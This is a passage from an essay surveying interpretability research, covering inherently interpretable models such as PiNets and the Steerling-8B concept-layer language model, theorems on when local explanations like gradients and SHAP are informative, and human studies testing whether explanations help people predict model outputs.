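ŷ = a + Σᵢ πᵢ(x) zᵢ

The zᵢ are inputs that people can read, which may or may not be the same as x. A neural network computes the coefficients πᵢ(x), and these are the explanation.

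Unlike a LIME fit, the equation accurately describes the computation, but it restricts the mapping very little. The function x² − y² has this form if the coefficients are x and −y. At x = 3, y = 2, the coefficients are 3 and −2, and the contributions are 9 and −4. But the sensitivity to x is 6, because changing x also changes its coefficient, so the coefficients don't show how the output would change if an input changed. Almost any function f fits the equation, since a network could set π₁ to f(x)/z₁ wherever z₁ is not 0, and every other coefficient to 0.

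Lobet and Chiaromonte found a version of this problem when they trained PiNets to detect triangles in artificial images of simple shapes. One version, with a crude final stage for computing coefficients, classified the images accurately, but its coefficients picked out the triangles hardly better than chance. A final stage that preserved the spatial layout of the image picked them out much better, and giving the network the correct pixels for 25 training images improved the explanations substantially. PiNets took about twice as long to train as ordinary networks.

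Their second test used satellite images of floods. A PiNet learned only from the number of flooded and dry pixels in each image, while a comparison network learned from a label for every pixel. The PiNet's error for the flooded area was 57% lower than the comparison network's. Its coefficients also formed a usable map of the water, although this map overlapped less with the hand-drawn one than the comparison network's did (0.26 against 0.33, where 1 is a perfect match). In this test, building in the explanation did not reduce accuracy on the task the PiNet was trained for.

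Lobet and Chiaromonte acknowledge that they have moved the black box from the features to the coefficients. A PiNet can show which pixels made up one output, but how it determines the coefficients from an image is as hard to understand as the workings of any other deep network.

### A language model with named concepts

The second project builds a language model with the kind of named variables that Olah assumes in his comparison with software. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs. All the results below come from its developers.

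At each position in a text, a language model computes a list of numbers h, and a final linear step turns h into a score for every possible word or part of a word. Steerling has an additional layer before that step, which splits h into three parts:

h = Σᵢ kᵢKᵢ + Σⱼ uⱼUⱼ + ε

Each Kᵢ is a direction for a named concept, and kᵢ is how active that concept is. The Uⱼ are directions for further concepts that training finds without labels, and ε is the remainder. Because the last step is linear, every score splits exactly into contributions from these parts. At most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute at any position.

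The concepts had to be named before training, so the developers used a language model to tag 44 million passages, grouped the tags into 33,732 concepts, and trained another model to label the whole training text of more than a trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The number of concepts is close to the number of object categories that Lillicrap and Kording cite, which fits their view that a capable model of a complicated world will need a long description. Nobody could memorise all the concepts, but a reader needs only the few that contributed to the output she is examining.

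An exact split guarantees little by itself, because ε makes the sum correct whatever the concepts mean. Madsen and colleagues therefore penalise the model in training when its concepts don't match their labels or leave too much to ε. In the base model, concepts account for 88% of the total size of the contributions, but this figure includes unnamed concepts, so it doesn't show how much of an output a person could read.

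To check the names, nine people looked at the words most characteristic of 100 concepts. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and were incoherent or noisy in 17%. In a second test on 34 concepts, people rated how well different names fitted the words. The machine-written names scored 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people scored 3.50. These results show that many of the names suit the text, but the variable inside the model may also encode something the name leaves out. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable called "sports" that also carries information about gender, so its name would mislead even though its numerical contribution would be correct.

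Another check is whether people can control the model through its concepts. After the main training run, roughly a third of the concepts tested never became active, however strongly the developers pushed the model towards them. Mentioning the concept in the prompt balanced relevance and fluency better than pushing did. After further training that included such pushes, pushing scored close to prompting.

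Madsen and colleagues explicitly don't claim that people can understand the entire model. The concept layer holds about 4% of the parameters, and an ordinary network computes which concepts are active. Someone can see that a concept called "state elections" raised the score of a word, but not how the earlier text made that concept active. She would still need sensitivities to the input or an account of the network's parts to see that.

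### What readability costs

Steerling's developers describe it as competitive with similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The averages below cover seven benchmarks for the base models and six for the versions trained to follow instructions, so the two columns can't be compared with each other.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
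| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base model is about 11% below the average of the other six, and the instruction-tuned version is about 26% below the average of its five rivals. All the rivals date from 2023 to early 2025. The table doesn't show how much of each gap is due to the concept layer rather than to less computation or different training data.

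Madsen and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training smaller models with and without the concept layer over a thousandfold range of computation. They conclude that the layer adds a small penalty that stays fixed as scale increases. Their fitted curves don't quite establish this, because error falls faster with computation in the models that have the layer. Taken literally, the curves imply that readable models would eventually outperform the others. The developers attribute the difference mostly to a handicap in the smallest models, where the layer makes up as much as 89% of the parameters. But if the smallest models distort the curves, the curves are a poor basis for estimating the gap at eight billion parameters.

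One of their design trials provides more direct evidence. When they removed ε, so that everything had to pass through the concepts, the model lost so much capability that they put ε back. Rudin's claim that readable models need not be less accurate is well supported for tables of meaningful inputs, but in this model even a vocabulary of more than 100,000 concepts, most of them unnamed, could not represent everything the network used.

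## How much does one point reveal about the whole function?

Someone who can't read a model has to infer its behaviour from what she can observe, such as an explanation of one output. Whether that explanation lets her conclude anything about other cases is partly a mathematical question. Researchers have proved several theorems about it since 2022, and the answer depends heavily on what she already knows about the function.

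### Random weights and edge detectors

An explanation can reveal something about a model only if it depends on the model. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues found that many saliency methods did badly even by this standard. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) summarises their two tests. In one, Adebayo's team replaced all of a network's weights with random ones, and in the other, they trained networks on data with shuffled labels. Many of the methods still produced nearly identical maps. The maps also often looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, which marks the outlines in an image without using any model or training data.

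Leavitt and Morcos think gradient-based maps seemed convincing because they tend to emphasise edges, which people notice. A map that outlines a cat's ears therefore seems to explain the label "cat", whether or not it reflects how the network chose that label.

Passing these tests is only a minimum requirement. The gradient of f at a case depends on f by definition, but so many different functions may have the same gradient there that knowing it reveals nothing about f elsewhere.

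### A definition of "informative"

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther and colleagues turn this worry into a definition. They start with the class F of functions that a person considers possible before she receives an explanation. Once she learns the output at a case x₀, only the functions with that output at x₀ remain, and these form the set F_predict. The explanation narrows this set to F_explain, the functions that would also have received the same explanation. If it rules out no further functions, it is *trivial*. For example, repeating the output as its own explanation is perfectly faithful but trivial.

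The gradient at one point can rule out some functions without narrowing down the possible outputs for other cases. A decision tree's output is constant between its splits, so its gradient is 0 at almost every case. Learning that the gradient is 0 at x₀ rules out only the trees that split exactly there. For any finite sample of other cases, moving that split slightly gives a tree that isn't ruled out and has the same outputs on the sample.

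Günther and colleagues therefore measure how flexible the remaining functions are, using a standard quantity called *Rademacher complexity*. Draw n random cases x₁, …, xₙ and toss a coin to give each a label σᵢ of +1 or −1. Then find the function in the class that best matches these meaningless labels, and average the quality of the match over many repetitions:

Rₙ(F) = E[ sup (1/n) Σ σᵢ g(xᵢ) ],

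where the supremum runs over all functions g in F. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, the highest possible value is 1, which means that the class can fit any labels at all. An explanation is *informative* if Rₙ(F_explain) < Rₙ(F_predict).

This condition is easy to satisfy when there are finitely many cases. Consider all functions on 20 bits with outputs of −1 or 1, and let n = 1. For someone who knows the output at one case, the complexity is 1 − 1/2²⁰, or about 0.999999. If she also learns the effect of flipping each of the 20 bits, it falls to 1 − 21/2²⁰, or about 0.99998. The flips count as informative even though they leave almost all of the function's outputs undetermined. Proving that an explanation is uninformative is therefore a strong result, but proving that it is informative may mean very little in practice. Günther and colleagues accept that they have not measured how much information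 an explanation gives, and that a person may be unable to extract it.

### Straight lines and wiggly lines

Suppose f is a straight line with a slope w between −1 and 1, and x is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1. A person learns that f(0) = 0. She is then given a random x and a label of 1 or −1 chosen by a coin toss, and she picks the slope that makes the label times f(x) as large as possible. This product is |x|, which averages 1/2. If she also learns the gradient, she knows w and therefore the whole function. She can no longer choose the slope to fit the label, so the product averages 0. The complexity, which is the average of the largest product she can achieve, therefore falls from 1/2 to 0.

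Now suppose that f may also wiggle around its line by up to 0.001. Two such functions are

f₁(x) = x + 0.001 sin(1,000,000x)

f₂(x) = −x + 0.001 sin(1,002,000x).

The functions f₁ and f₂ both have an output of 0 and a slope of 1,001 at x = 0. But at x = 1, f₁ is about 1 and f₂ is about −1. Someone who knows only the output and slope at 0 cannot tell whether the function rises or falls overall.

Günther and colleagues prove that the gradient is never informative for this class by altering a function only near x₀. Let g be any candidate with the same output as f at x₀, and suppose we draw n random cases. With probability 1, none of them is exactly x₀, so some small ball around x₀ contains none of them. We can then build a new function that equals f within half the ball's radius, equals g outside the ball, and changes smoothly from f to g in between. This function has f's gradient at x₀, so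 it is consistent with the explanation, but it has the same outputs as g on all n cases. The class can therefore still fit any labels after the explanation that it could fit before.

The proof works for any n, because one can always choose a smaller ball. It also works for the class of all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1. Collecting more gradients does not help, since one can alter the function around every explained case in the same way.

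### Which methods fail on which functions

This alteration would not work against SHAP, which depends on outputs far from x₀. Because SHAP is complete, anyone who knows the output and the SHAP values can work out the function's average output, which is a fact about the whole function. If the function is constant on each cell of a known grid, knowing this average makes the explanation informative, given enough random cases.

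This constraint does not apply to decision trees of unlimited depth. Apart from the model's average output, the SHAP values at x₀ depend only on cases that share at least one input value with x₀. A deep enough tree can fit any finite sample using tiny regions that contain none of those cases, then adjust its output elsewhere to reach the required average.

The result holds even for additive models, if the curve for each input can be an arbitrarily deep tree. For these models, SHAP exactly recovers each input's contribution relative to the average. A rejected applicant would learn exactly how much her income counted, but nothing about how much it would count for someone who earned £1 more. The pneumonia model that Weld and Bansal describe avoids this problem because a doctor can see the entire curve.

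Günther and colleagues also study *anchors*, which are rules such as "income above £40,000 and debt below £5,000". An anchor's *precision* is the share of the cases it covers that get the same decision. An anchor with 99% precision is uninformative for deep trees, because the exceptions could include any finite number of random cases. An anchor with no exceptions is informative for any tree.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
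|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions; all polynomials; wiggly lines | Straight lines; polynomials with limited degree and coefficients; functions with limited gradient and curvature |
| SHAP | Trees of any depth; additive models made from them | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | – | Trees of any depth |
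| Any counterfactual | Trees of any depth; all continuous functions | Trees of limited depth |
| Nearest counterfactual | – | Trees of any depth; all continuous functions |

The results for trees of limited depth require enough random cases. A counterfactual rules out every nearer change of decision only if it is the nearest one, and Günther and colleagues point out that practical software never guarantees finding the nearest.

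### From a point to a neighbourhood

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight common methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP and integrated gradients, all approximate f locally. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood they use and in how they measure the error. It therefore matters how far from the case an approximation holds.

To know how well the gradient at x₀ predicts f nearby, we must limit how fast the gradient changes as well as how steep f can be. With only a limit on steepness, f could still switch from its steepest rise to its steepest fall within a tiny distance. If the gradients at any two points differ by at most β times the distance between them, the linear approximation at x₀ is wrong by at most βd²/2 at a distance of d. For x² − y², β is 2, so the error is at most d². The error is exactly d² when we start from x = 3,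 y = 2 and change only x.

Someone could certify that the gradient changes slowly within a stated radius of x₀, without assuming that f is smooth everywhere. Günther and colleagues prove that a gradient with such a certificate is informative for any class of differentiable functions with a shared limit on steepness. Anchors without exceptions and nearest counterfactuals are informative for a similar reason, since each includes a claim about a whole region.

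People who receive a certificate also need a reason to trust it. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) consider an auditor, or a group of users, who suspect that a provider's explanations are misleading. The group can pool the decisions and explanations it has received and check them for consistency. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove upper and lower bounds on the number of queries this takes and conclude that such auditing is hard.

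The neighbourhood in which a gradient is reliable is only a small part of the input space. Suppose that β is 2 and a person tolerates an error of 0.01, so that each gradient covers a radius of 0.1. If every input runs from 0 to 1, she needs at least 32 such neighbourhoods to cover the space of two inputs, and at least 3.9 billion for ten. She can't learn the whole mapping from smoothness alone, so the gradients must also follow some simple pattern.

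### Attributions with a distant baseline

An explanation can be informative without answering a particular question. Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether attributions can be used to answer questions about a model's behaviour near a given input, such as whether raising an applicant's income would raise the output.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis test. A user considers two hypotheses about what happens when one input moves by up to δ in either direction, for instance that the output rises with the input or that it falls. She sees only the attribution at x, then keeps or rejects the first hypothesis. She may choose partly at random. Her *specificity* is the chance that she keeps the first hypothesis when it is true, and her *true-positive rate* is the chance that she rejects it when the second is true. They calculate each rate for the model on which she does worst. If she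 ignores the attribution and rejects with probability τ, the two rates are 1 − τ and τ, which sum to 1. They prove that with any complete and linear attribution method, including SHAP and integrated gradients, no test can raise this sum above 1.

The theorem has two main conditions. Some of the baseline must lie outside the interval the user asks about, and the class must include functions that follow either hypothesis near x and consist of linear pieces elsewhere. Large enough networks with the common ReLU activation can compute such functions.

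A model with one input shows why the theorem is true. Let the case be x = 2 and the baseline 0, and compare

A(x) = 1 + (x − 1)²

C(x) = 3 − (x − 1)².

Both functions output 2 at the case and 2 at the baseline. Completeness therefore requires an attribution of 0 for both, although A has a slope of 2 at the case and C has a slope of −2. A constant function would also get 0. Changing a function's output at 0, while keeping its behaviour near x = 2, can give the attribution any value. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs, because when a model uses only one of them, that input must get the attribution it would get if it were the model's only input.

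An attribution of 0 therefore does not show that the output is insensitive to an input, and a positive attribution does not show that raising the input would raise the output. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that made the first inference, concluding from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival results.

### Why the gradient does better

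The gradient distinguishes A from C. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a small enough δ, a test based on the gradient can determine without error whether the output is nearly flat or changes noticeably within δ of the case. This seems to contradict Günther and colleagues, who found the gradient uninformative for differentiable functions in general.

The conflict comes from the phrase "small enough". The function Mt² has a slope of 0 at t = 0, but it changes by Mδ² within a distance of δ, which exceeds any given threshold if M is large enough. A smaller δ would work for each M, but no single δ works for every M, because the size of the neighbourhood that the gradient describes depends on the curvature. Bilodeau and colleagues state the proposition with one δ for a whole class of functions, so it seems to need a limit on curvature that they leave out. With that limit, the two papers agree.

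A limit on curvature would not help the complete and linear methods in the same way, since A and C are both smooth. These methods have trouble because their baseline is far away. Bilodeau and colleagues also consider an average over models instead of the worst one. For f(x) = axⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, they report that the attribution has the opposite sign to the slope in 25% to 50% of models.

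This range seems to require that the baseline average 0, a condition their statement omits. With n = 2, the sign is wrong in about 31% of the models if the baseline is equally likely to be −0.8 or 0.8, but in only about 2% if it is always 0.8. When the baseline is fixed, the difference between two nearby outputs mostly reflects the slope.

### Eight datasets

Trained networks might avoid these failures, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested some. They used five tabular datasets (on wine, credit applications, chess, proteins and abalone) and three image datasets (handwritten digits, clothing and small colour photographs). For each dataset they trained ten networks from different random starting points and applied five attribution methods to 20 test cases.

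To find the right answers, they moved one input at a time through 20 values, up to 10% of its range in either direction, and ran the network on each. They then checked whether the attribution could predict if raising or lowering the input would increase the output on average, and if moving the input changed the output by an unusually large amount.

SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some tables but not others. On images, every method performed close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that the networks trained on tables may be simple enough for a gradient to describe a wider neighbourhood.

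The image results are for single pixels, with ten sampled per test. People rarely want to know what one pixel does, and a method might do better on whole regions. However, the results were similar when the inputs moved by as little as 1% of their range, so shrinking the neighbourhood within reason did not make the gradient perform much better.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing a definite question directly by running the model many times. Suppose that the output never changes faster than the input, and the question is whether moving an input by up to 0.05 can change the output by 0.01. By their formula, each randomly chosen value has a 0.4 chance of revealing such a change if there is one. Five evaluations would have a 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, chance of finding it, and would never report a change that doesn't exist. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of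 inputs that can move together. For ten inputs, the chance per evaluation is about 0.4¹⁰, or one in 9,500, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 evaluations.

This remedy is itself a form of sensitivity analysis, since the analyst changes inputs and records the effect on the output. The results of Bilodeau and colleagues are therefore evidence against summarising a model's behaviour in one number per input, relative to a distant baseline, but much weaker evidence against sensitivities as such.

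### Correlated inputs

When inputs are correlated, interventional SHAP values depend partly on cases that never occur, and Günther and colleagues prove that this can make them uninformative. Their proof uses functions on a grid whose data all lie on the diagonal, but the example from Janzing and colleagues, with two bits that are always equal and 0 and 1 equally common, is enough to show the idea. If f(0, 0) = 0 and f(1, 1) = 1, the interventional SHAP values at (1, 1) are

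φ₁ = [1 + f(1, 0) − f(0, 1)] / 4

φ₂ = [1 + f(0, 1) − f(1, 0)] / 4.

They always sum to 1/2, but the split between them depends entirely on two outputs that no real case produces. Two models that agree on all real cases can therefore have any split.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, argue more broadly that no ranking of correlated inputs by importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The paper is a preprint by independent researchers, with no sign yet of peer review.

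Here, a ranking is *faithful* to a model if it puts one input above another whenever the model relies more on the first. It is *stable* if it is the same for every model that training might produce. It is *complete* if it orders every pair of inputs. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to whether attributions add up. Suppose income and debt are correlated, and training produces a model that relies more on income with one random seed and more on debt with another. A complete ranking has to put one of them first. If it is also stable, it puts the same one first for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of the models.

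This short proof is correct, but it follows almost immediately from the assumption that both models can occur. Caraker and colleagues' evidence that this happens is more interesting than the proof. They report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging importance scores over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties where the order is unclear.

Their numerical predictions are less reliable. For boosted decision trees with a correlation of 0.9, their basic formula predicts that the favoured input should get 5.3 times the importance of the other, but they measured ratios between 1.3 and 2.5. They also wrongly say that Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, when SHAP has both. A proof checker verified 305 of their statements, but this cannot show that the assumptions hold for real models.

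The result concerns overall importance across many retrained models, whereas the other theorems concern one case in one model. If two models rely on different inputs, correct accounts of them should differ. So the result limits what a person can learn about the data or the training recipe from a single model, but not what she can learn about the function that model computes.

### Are trained networks more regular?

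A defender of local explanations can reply that the theorems allow for functions nobody would ever train. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a line with a million-fold wiggle. Günther and colleagues would accept this reasoning because they define informativeness relative to prior knowledge, so someone who knows that her model is smooth can start from a smaller class of functions.

The reply also reveals a limit of their definition, which ignores how probable each function is. Suppose someone believes that 99% of models like hers are nearly straight lines and 1% are wiggly. If she finds a slope of 1 at one point, she can be fairly confident that the function rises at about that rate elsewhere. The gradient is still uninformative by their definition, because Rademacher complexity depends on the best-fitting remaining function, however improbable. Günther and colleagues conclude that,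 without assurances of simplicity or stability, one "cannot deduce any tangible information" from current local explanations. They are right about deduction, but people usually have to rely on probable inference.

However, accuracy on test data is not enough to justify her confidence. The function f₁ never differs from the line x by more than 0.001, so an accuracy test would hardly ever distinguish them, even though the slope at 0 is 1,001 for f₁ and 1 for the line.

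The experiments of Bilodeau and colleagues partly support the reply. Gradients did better than guessing on some of the tabular datasets, as one would expect if those networks were fairly smooth. But gradients failed on the image networks, which were also trained in the ordinary way. The reply also fails for SHAP and integrated gradients, which did badly on nearly all the trained networks.

Engineers can also make networks more regular. Günther and colleagues cite work that built accurate image classifiers with low curvature, but they warn that such classifiers still form a complex class, so a gradient might be informative about them without being useful. Another approach limits how steep a network can be, but that alone doesn't meet their condition, which also limits how fast the gradient changes.

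To settle this, researchers would need to measure how fast the error of a local explanation grows with distance in the models people actually use. They could compute gradients at many real cases, use them to predict the outputs after realistic changes, and compare these predictions with the model's actual outputs. They should change several inputs at once, because changing one at a time would miss interactions. If the error is still small at the typical distance between two loan applicants, one applicant's explanation reveals a good deal about the other's. If the error grows large well before that distance, each explanation holds for little more than its own case. Measuring average errors would be enough to justify probable inferences, but a guarantee for every nearby case would require a proven bound on curvature, because random tests can miss narrow exceptions.

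A proof of robustness, which shows that a classifier's decision stays the same within some radius, is informative for any function, as is a nearest counterfactual. But finding that a tiny change to an image flips its label does not show that the gradient is misleading. A linear model can be so steep that a tiny change flips its decision, and its gradient still describes it completely. The gradient would be misleading if it changed direction over such small distances.

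## Do people predict a model better when told which inputs matter?

Theorems about deduction can't settle whether explanations help people who also guess and use background knowledge, so researchers have run experiments. The usual experiment is a *simulation test*, in which people study some of a model's outputs, with or without explanations, and then predict its outputs for new cases. The explanations have helped if the people who saw them predict more accurately.

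Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed tests of this kind in 2017. Hase and Bansal (2020) ran two versions in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. In *forward simulation*, a person predicts the output for a new input. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person sees an input, its output and sometimes an explanation, then predicts the output after a given change to the input. This is close to the "what if" test that Weld and Bansal (a different Bansal) proposed.

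A poorly designed study can make useless explanations look good. LIME's explanations, for example, include an estimate of the model's output, so anyone who sees the explanation of a test case can read off the answer. Hase and Bansal therefore explained some cases and tested people on others. People can also predict an accurate model without knowing how it works. If a classifier labels 95% of animals correctly, someone who recognises the animals can predict 95% of its outputs. The usual remedy is to test people on equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs.

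### Wolves in the snow

In one of the original experiments with LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues asked online workers to choose between two classifiers of posts about Christianity and atheism. One scored 94% on held-out posts but only 57% on web pages from other sources. The other, trained after many irrelevant words were removed, scored 89% and 69%. Each worker saw explanations of a few posts, and most chose the second classifier, which did better on the web pages despite its lower held-out score. Workers did even better when an algorithm picked posts that covered many of the important words without repetition. People therefore learned something about the classifier as a whole from a few well-chosen local explanations. However, Ribeiro and colleagues didn't ask people to predict outputs in any of the original experiments, and because every group in this one saw explanations of some kind, it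 doesn't show how people would have done with only the posts and outputs.

In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations of the same ten predictions, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The change is large, though some of it may have come from looking at the pictures twice.

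### Personal records and film reviews

Hase and Bansal had 32 students make 2,166 predictions of two networks' outputs. One network classified people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other classified sentences from film reviews by whether they were positive. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples and made predictions, then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. Without explanations, they were right about 71% of the time on the personal records and 63% on the reviews. The table gives the change in percentage points after explanations, with 95% confidence intervals, for both kinds of test combined.

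| Explanation | Personal records | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.3 (±8.8) | +1.0 (±9.6) |
| Anchors | +5.0 (±8.6) | +1.7 (±9.4) |
| Steps to a different output | +5.3 (±10.1) | −1.9 (±13.3) |
| Similar known example | +1.7 (±10.1) | +3.7 (±9.7) |
| All four together | +0.3 (±10.3) | +3.8 (±11.1) |

Only LIME on the personal records gave a statistically significant improvement (p = 0.014). This evidence is modest, because if no method worked, the best of ten independent comparisons would have a p-value this low about 13% of the time. The intervals for the other methods are too wide to rule out useful effects.

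One of the failures shows how a list of weights can mislead. The review network judged "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" to be positive. Replacing "bittersweet", "rich" and "human" with "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid" made the output negative. LIME had given each of the original words a weight below 0.04, against a constant of 0.91, so a student who trusted the weights would have expected no change. LIME estimates the effect of removing a word, not of replacing it with another word such as "devoid". The original words may also have mattered more together than separately.

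### Eight correct coefficients

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) in effect tested whether people do better when given sensitivities that are exactly right everywhere, because it used linear models, whose coefficients are their sensitivities in every case. The paper reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. In the first, 1,250 people worked with apartment prices in New York. Some saw a model with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one with eight. Half of each group also saw the coefficients. Everyone who had a model first saw its predictions for ten apartments, then guessed its predictions for new ones.

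People who saw two coefficients guessed the model's predictions best. People who saw eight did worst, even worse than people who saw none. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned this comparison, but they found the same pattern in a second experiment with 750 people and lower prices. Anyone with a calculator could have worked out the eight-input model's predictions exactly. The result suggests that most people didn't do the arithmetic and that the extra numbers made guessing harder, as one would expect if working memory is as limited as the case for building blocks assumes.

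Seeing the coefficients also made people worse at correcting a model's mistake. The models added $350,000 for each bathroom, so they greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the coefficients stayed closer to the model's price than people who could not. In the fourth experiment, this gap essentially disappeared when a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual. The coefficients had therefore probably distracted people from the odd layout.

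### Where a model looks and what it sees there

For image classifiers, the most careful test comes from Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They criticise testing the same people first without explanations and then with them, because people may improve through practice, so each of their 1,150 participants saw only one kind of explanation or none. In each of three sessions, a participant studied five images with the model's outputs, then predicted the outputs for seven new images shown without explanations. A control group saw maps of what was visually striking in each image, computed without the model.

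One of the three tasks used a husky and wolf classifier biased in the same way as Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier. Another used leaves from two plant families that non-experts can't tell apart by shape. The third used kit foxes and red foxes, which an ImageNet classifier often confused. The table gives the participants' accuracy relative to people who saw no explanations, combined over the three sessions. An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement.

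| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Occlusion, a simple form of local sensitivity analysis, covers one patch of the image at a time and records the change in the output. Grad-CAM uses gradients at a late layer of the network to highlight broad regions. In the last husky session, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted 84% of the outputs, compared with 63% for people who had seen no maps. This is good evidence that people can learn a rule from sensitivities in a few cases and apply it to new ones. No method helped people predict the outputs for the foxes.

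Colin and colleagues first checked whether the maps that helped people least were also the least faithful to the model. They measured faithfulness by deleting the pixels a map ranked highest and seeing how far the classifier's score fell. Faithfulness did not predict usefulness, and the more faithful methods were if anything slightly less useful. Differences in the maps' visual complexity did not explain the failure on foxes either.

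They suggest instead that an attribution map shows which parts of an image affect a model's output, but not which properties of those parts matter. If a map highlights the background of a wolf photograph, a person can see the snow, but if it highlights a fox's ears, she still doesn't know whether the classifier responds to their width, shape or colour. In support of this, Colin and colleagues found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike.

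This explanation is plausible, but a correlation over three tasks can't establish it. The fox classifier may also have had no rule simple enough to learn from 15 pictures, half of which it had got wrong. People who saw no explanations predicted only about 60% of its outputs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The film reviews also complicate the explanation, because LIME's lists of words gave no clear benefit there, even though a word, unlike a patch of pixels, largely shows what it is.

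Naming an input doesn't always solve the problem in tables of data, either. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, give the example of a loan refused because the applicant's "income" and "character" were too low. She knows what income is, but "character" could mean many things. They developed a questionnaire, tested on 1,440 people, to help model builders choose inputs that people find understandable.

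In *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) concludes, in line with the experiments he ran with Colin, that attributions are enough to reveal biases in simple settings but not in complex ones. His remedy includes CRAFT, a method that extracts concepts from a network's activations and shows people example images of each. It is meant to show what the network is responding to, which attributions leave out. When Fel and colleagues introduced CRAFT in 2023, they reported that it significantly improved people's performance in two of three test scenarios. But Colin and colleagues cite an experiment in which neither a different concept-based method nor counterfactual explanations helped people identify the properties that biased a classifier of artificial images.

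### Cues that nobody has thought of

The students in the husky experiment could see the snow and had learned about misleading correlations in class. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested a harder case, in which people don't know what to look for. They added a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class, so that the classifier relied on it. Then they asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use.

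Some people received a warning about possible misleading cues and others did not. They saw SmoothGrad maps, a ranking of influential training images, TCAV results, or no explanation. TCAV measures how much an output depends on a concept the user specifies, such as stripes. None of the explanations helped people detect the fault unless they had been warned, and then only TCAV helped, and only for visible cues.

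The ratings measure willingness to use a model, so this is not a simulation test. Someone might notice the stripes and recommend the classifier anyway. But Adebayo and colleagues also compared the explanations without relying on people. On images that lacked the cue, explanations of faulty and normal classifiers did not differ enough to reveal the fault conclusively. Attribution maps also sometimes highlighted a cue that the classifier was not using. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to measure whether explanations reveal unknown cues, and argues that some explanations may. However, a person may not notice a difference between two sets of explanations even if a computer can find one.

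Adebayo and colleagues recommend using attributions to test for a cue that someone already suspects, on images that contain it. Attributions can still suggest a cue that no one had suspected, if it is as easy to recognise as snow. In the talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim (2023) also accepted that saliency maps may be useful for generating hypotheses when little is at stake.

### Explanations in terms that people lack

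Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) raise another possibility in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. Attribution maps may show something real that people cannot comprehend, perhaps because pixels are an unnatural medium for explaining a decision. When people can't distinguish a trained network's maps from an untrained one's, either the maps are the same or the comparison misses a difference that matters for the network's computation. Hewitt and colleagues think networks have concepts of their own and that people need new words for them.

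This could be true of gradients, which are accurate by definition and may contain patterns that nobody has learned to read. It doesn't resolve the problem Bilodeau and colleagues found with SHAP and integrated gradients, because if two functions get the same attribution, no vocabulary will help a reader tell them apart. To test the suggestion, somebody would have to teach people the missing terms and check whether they predict better.

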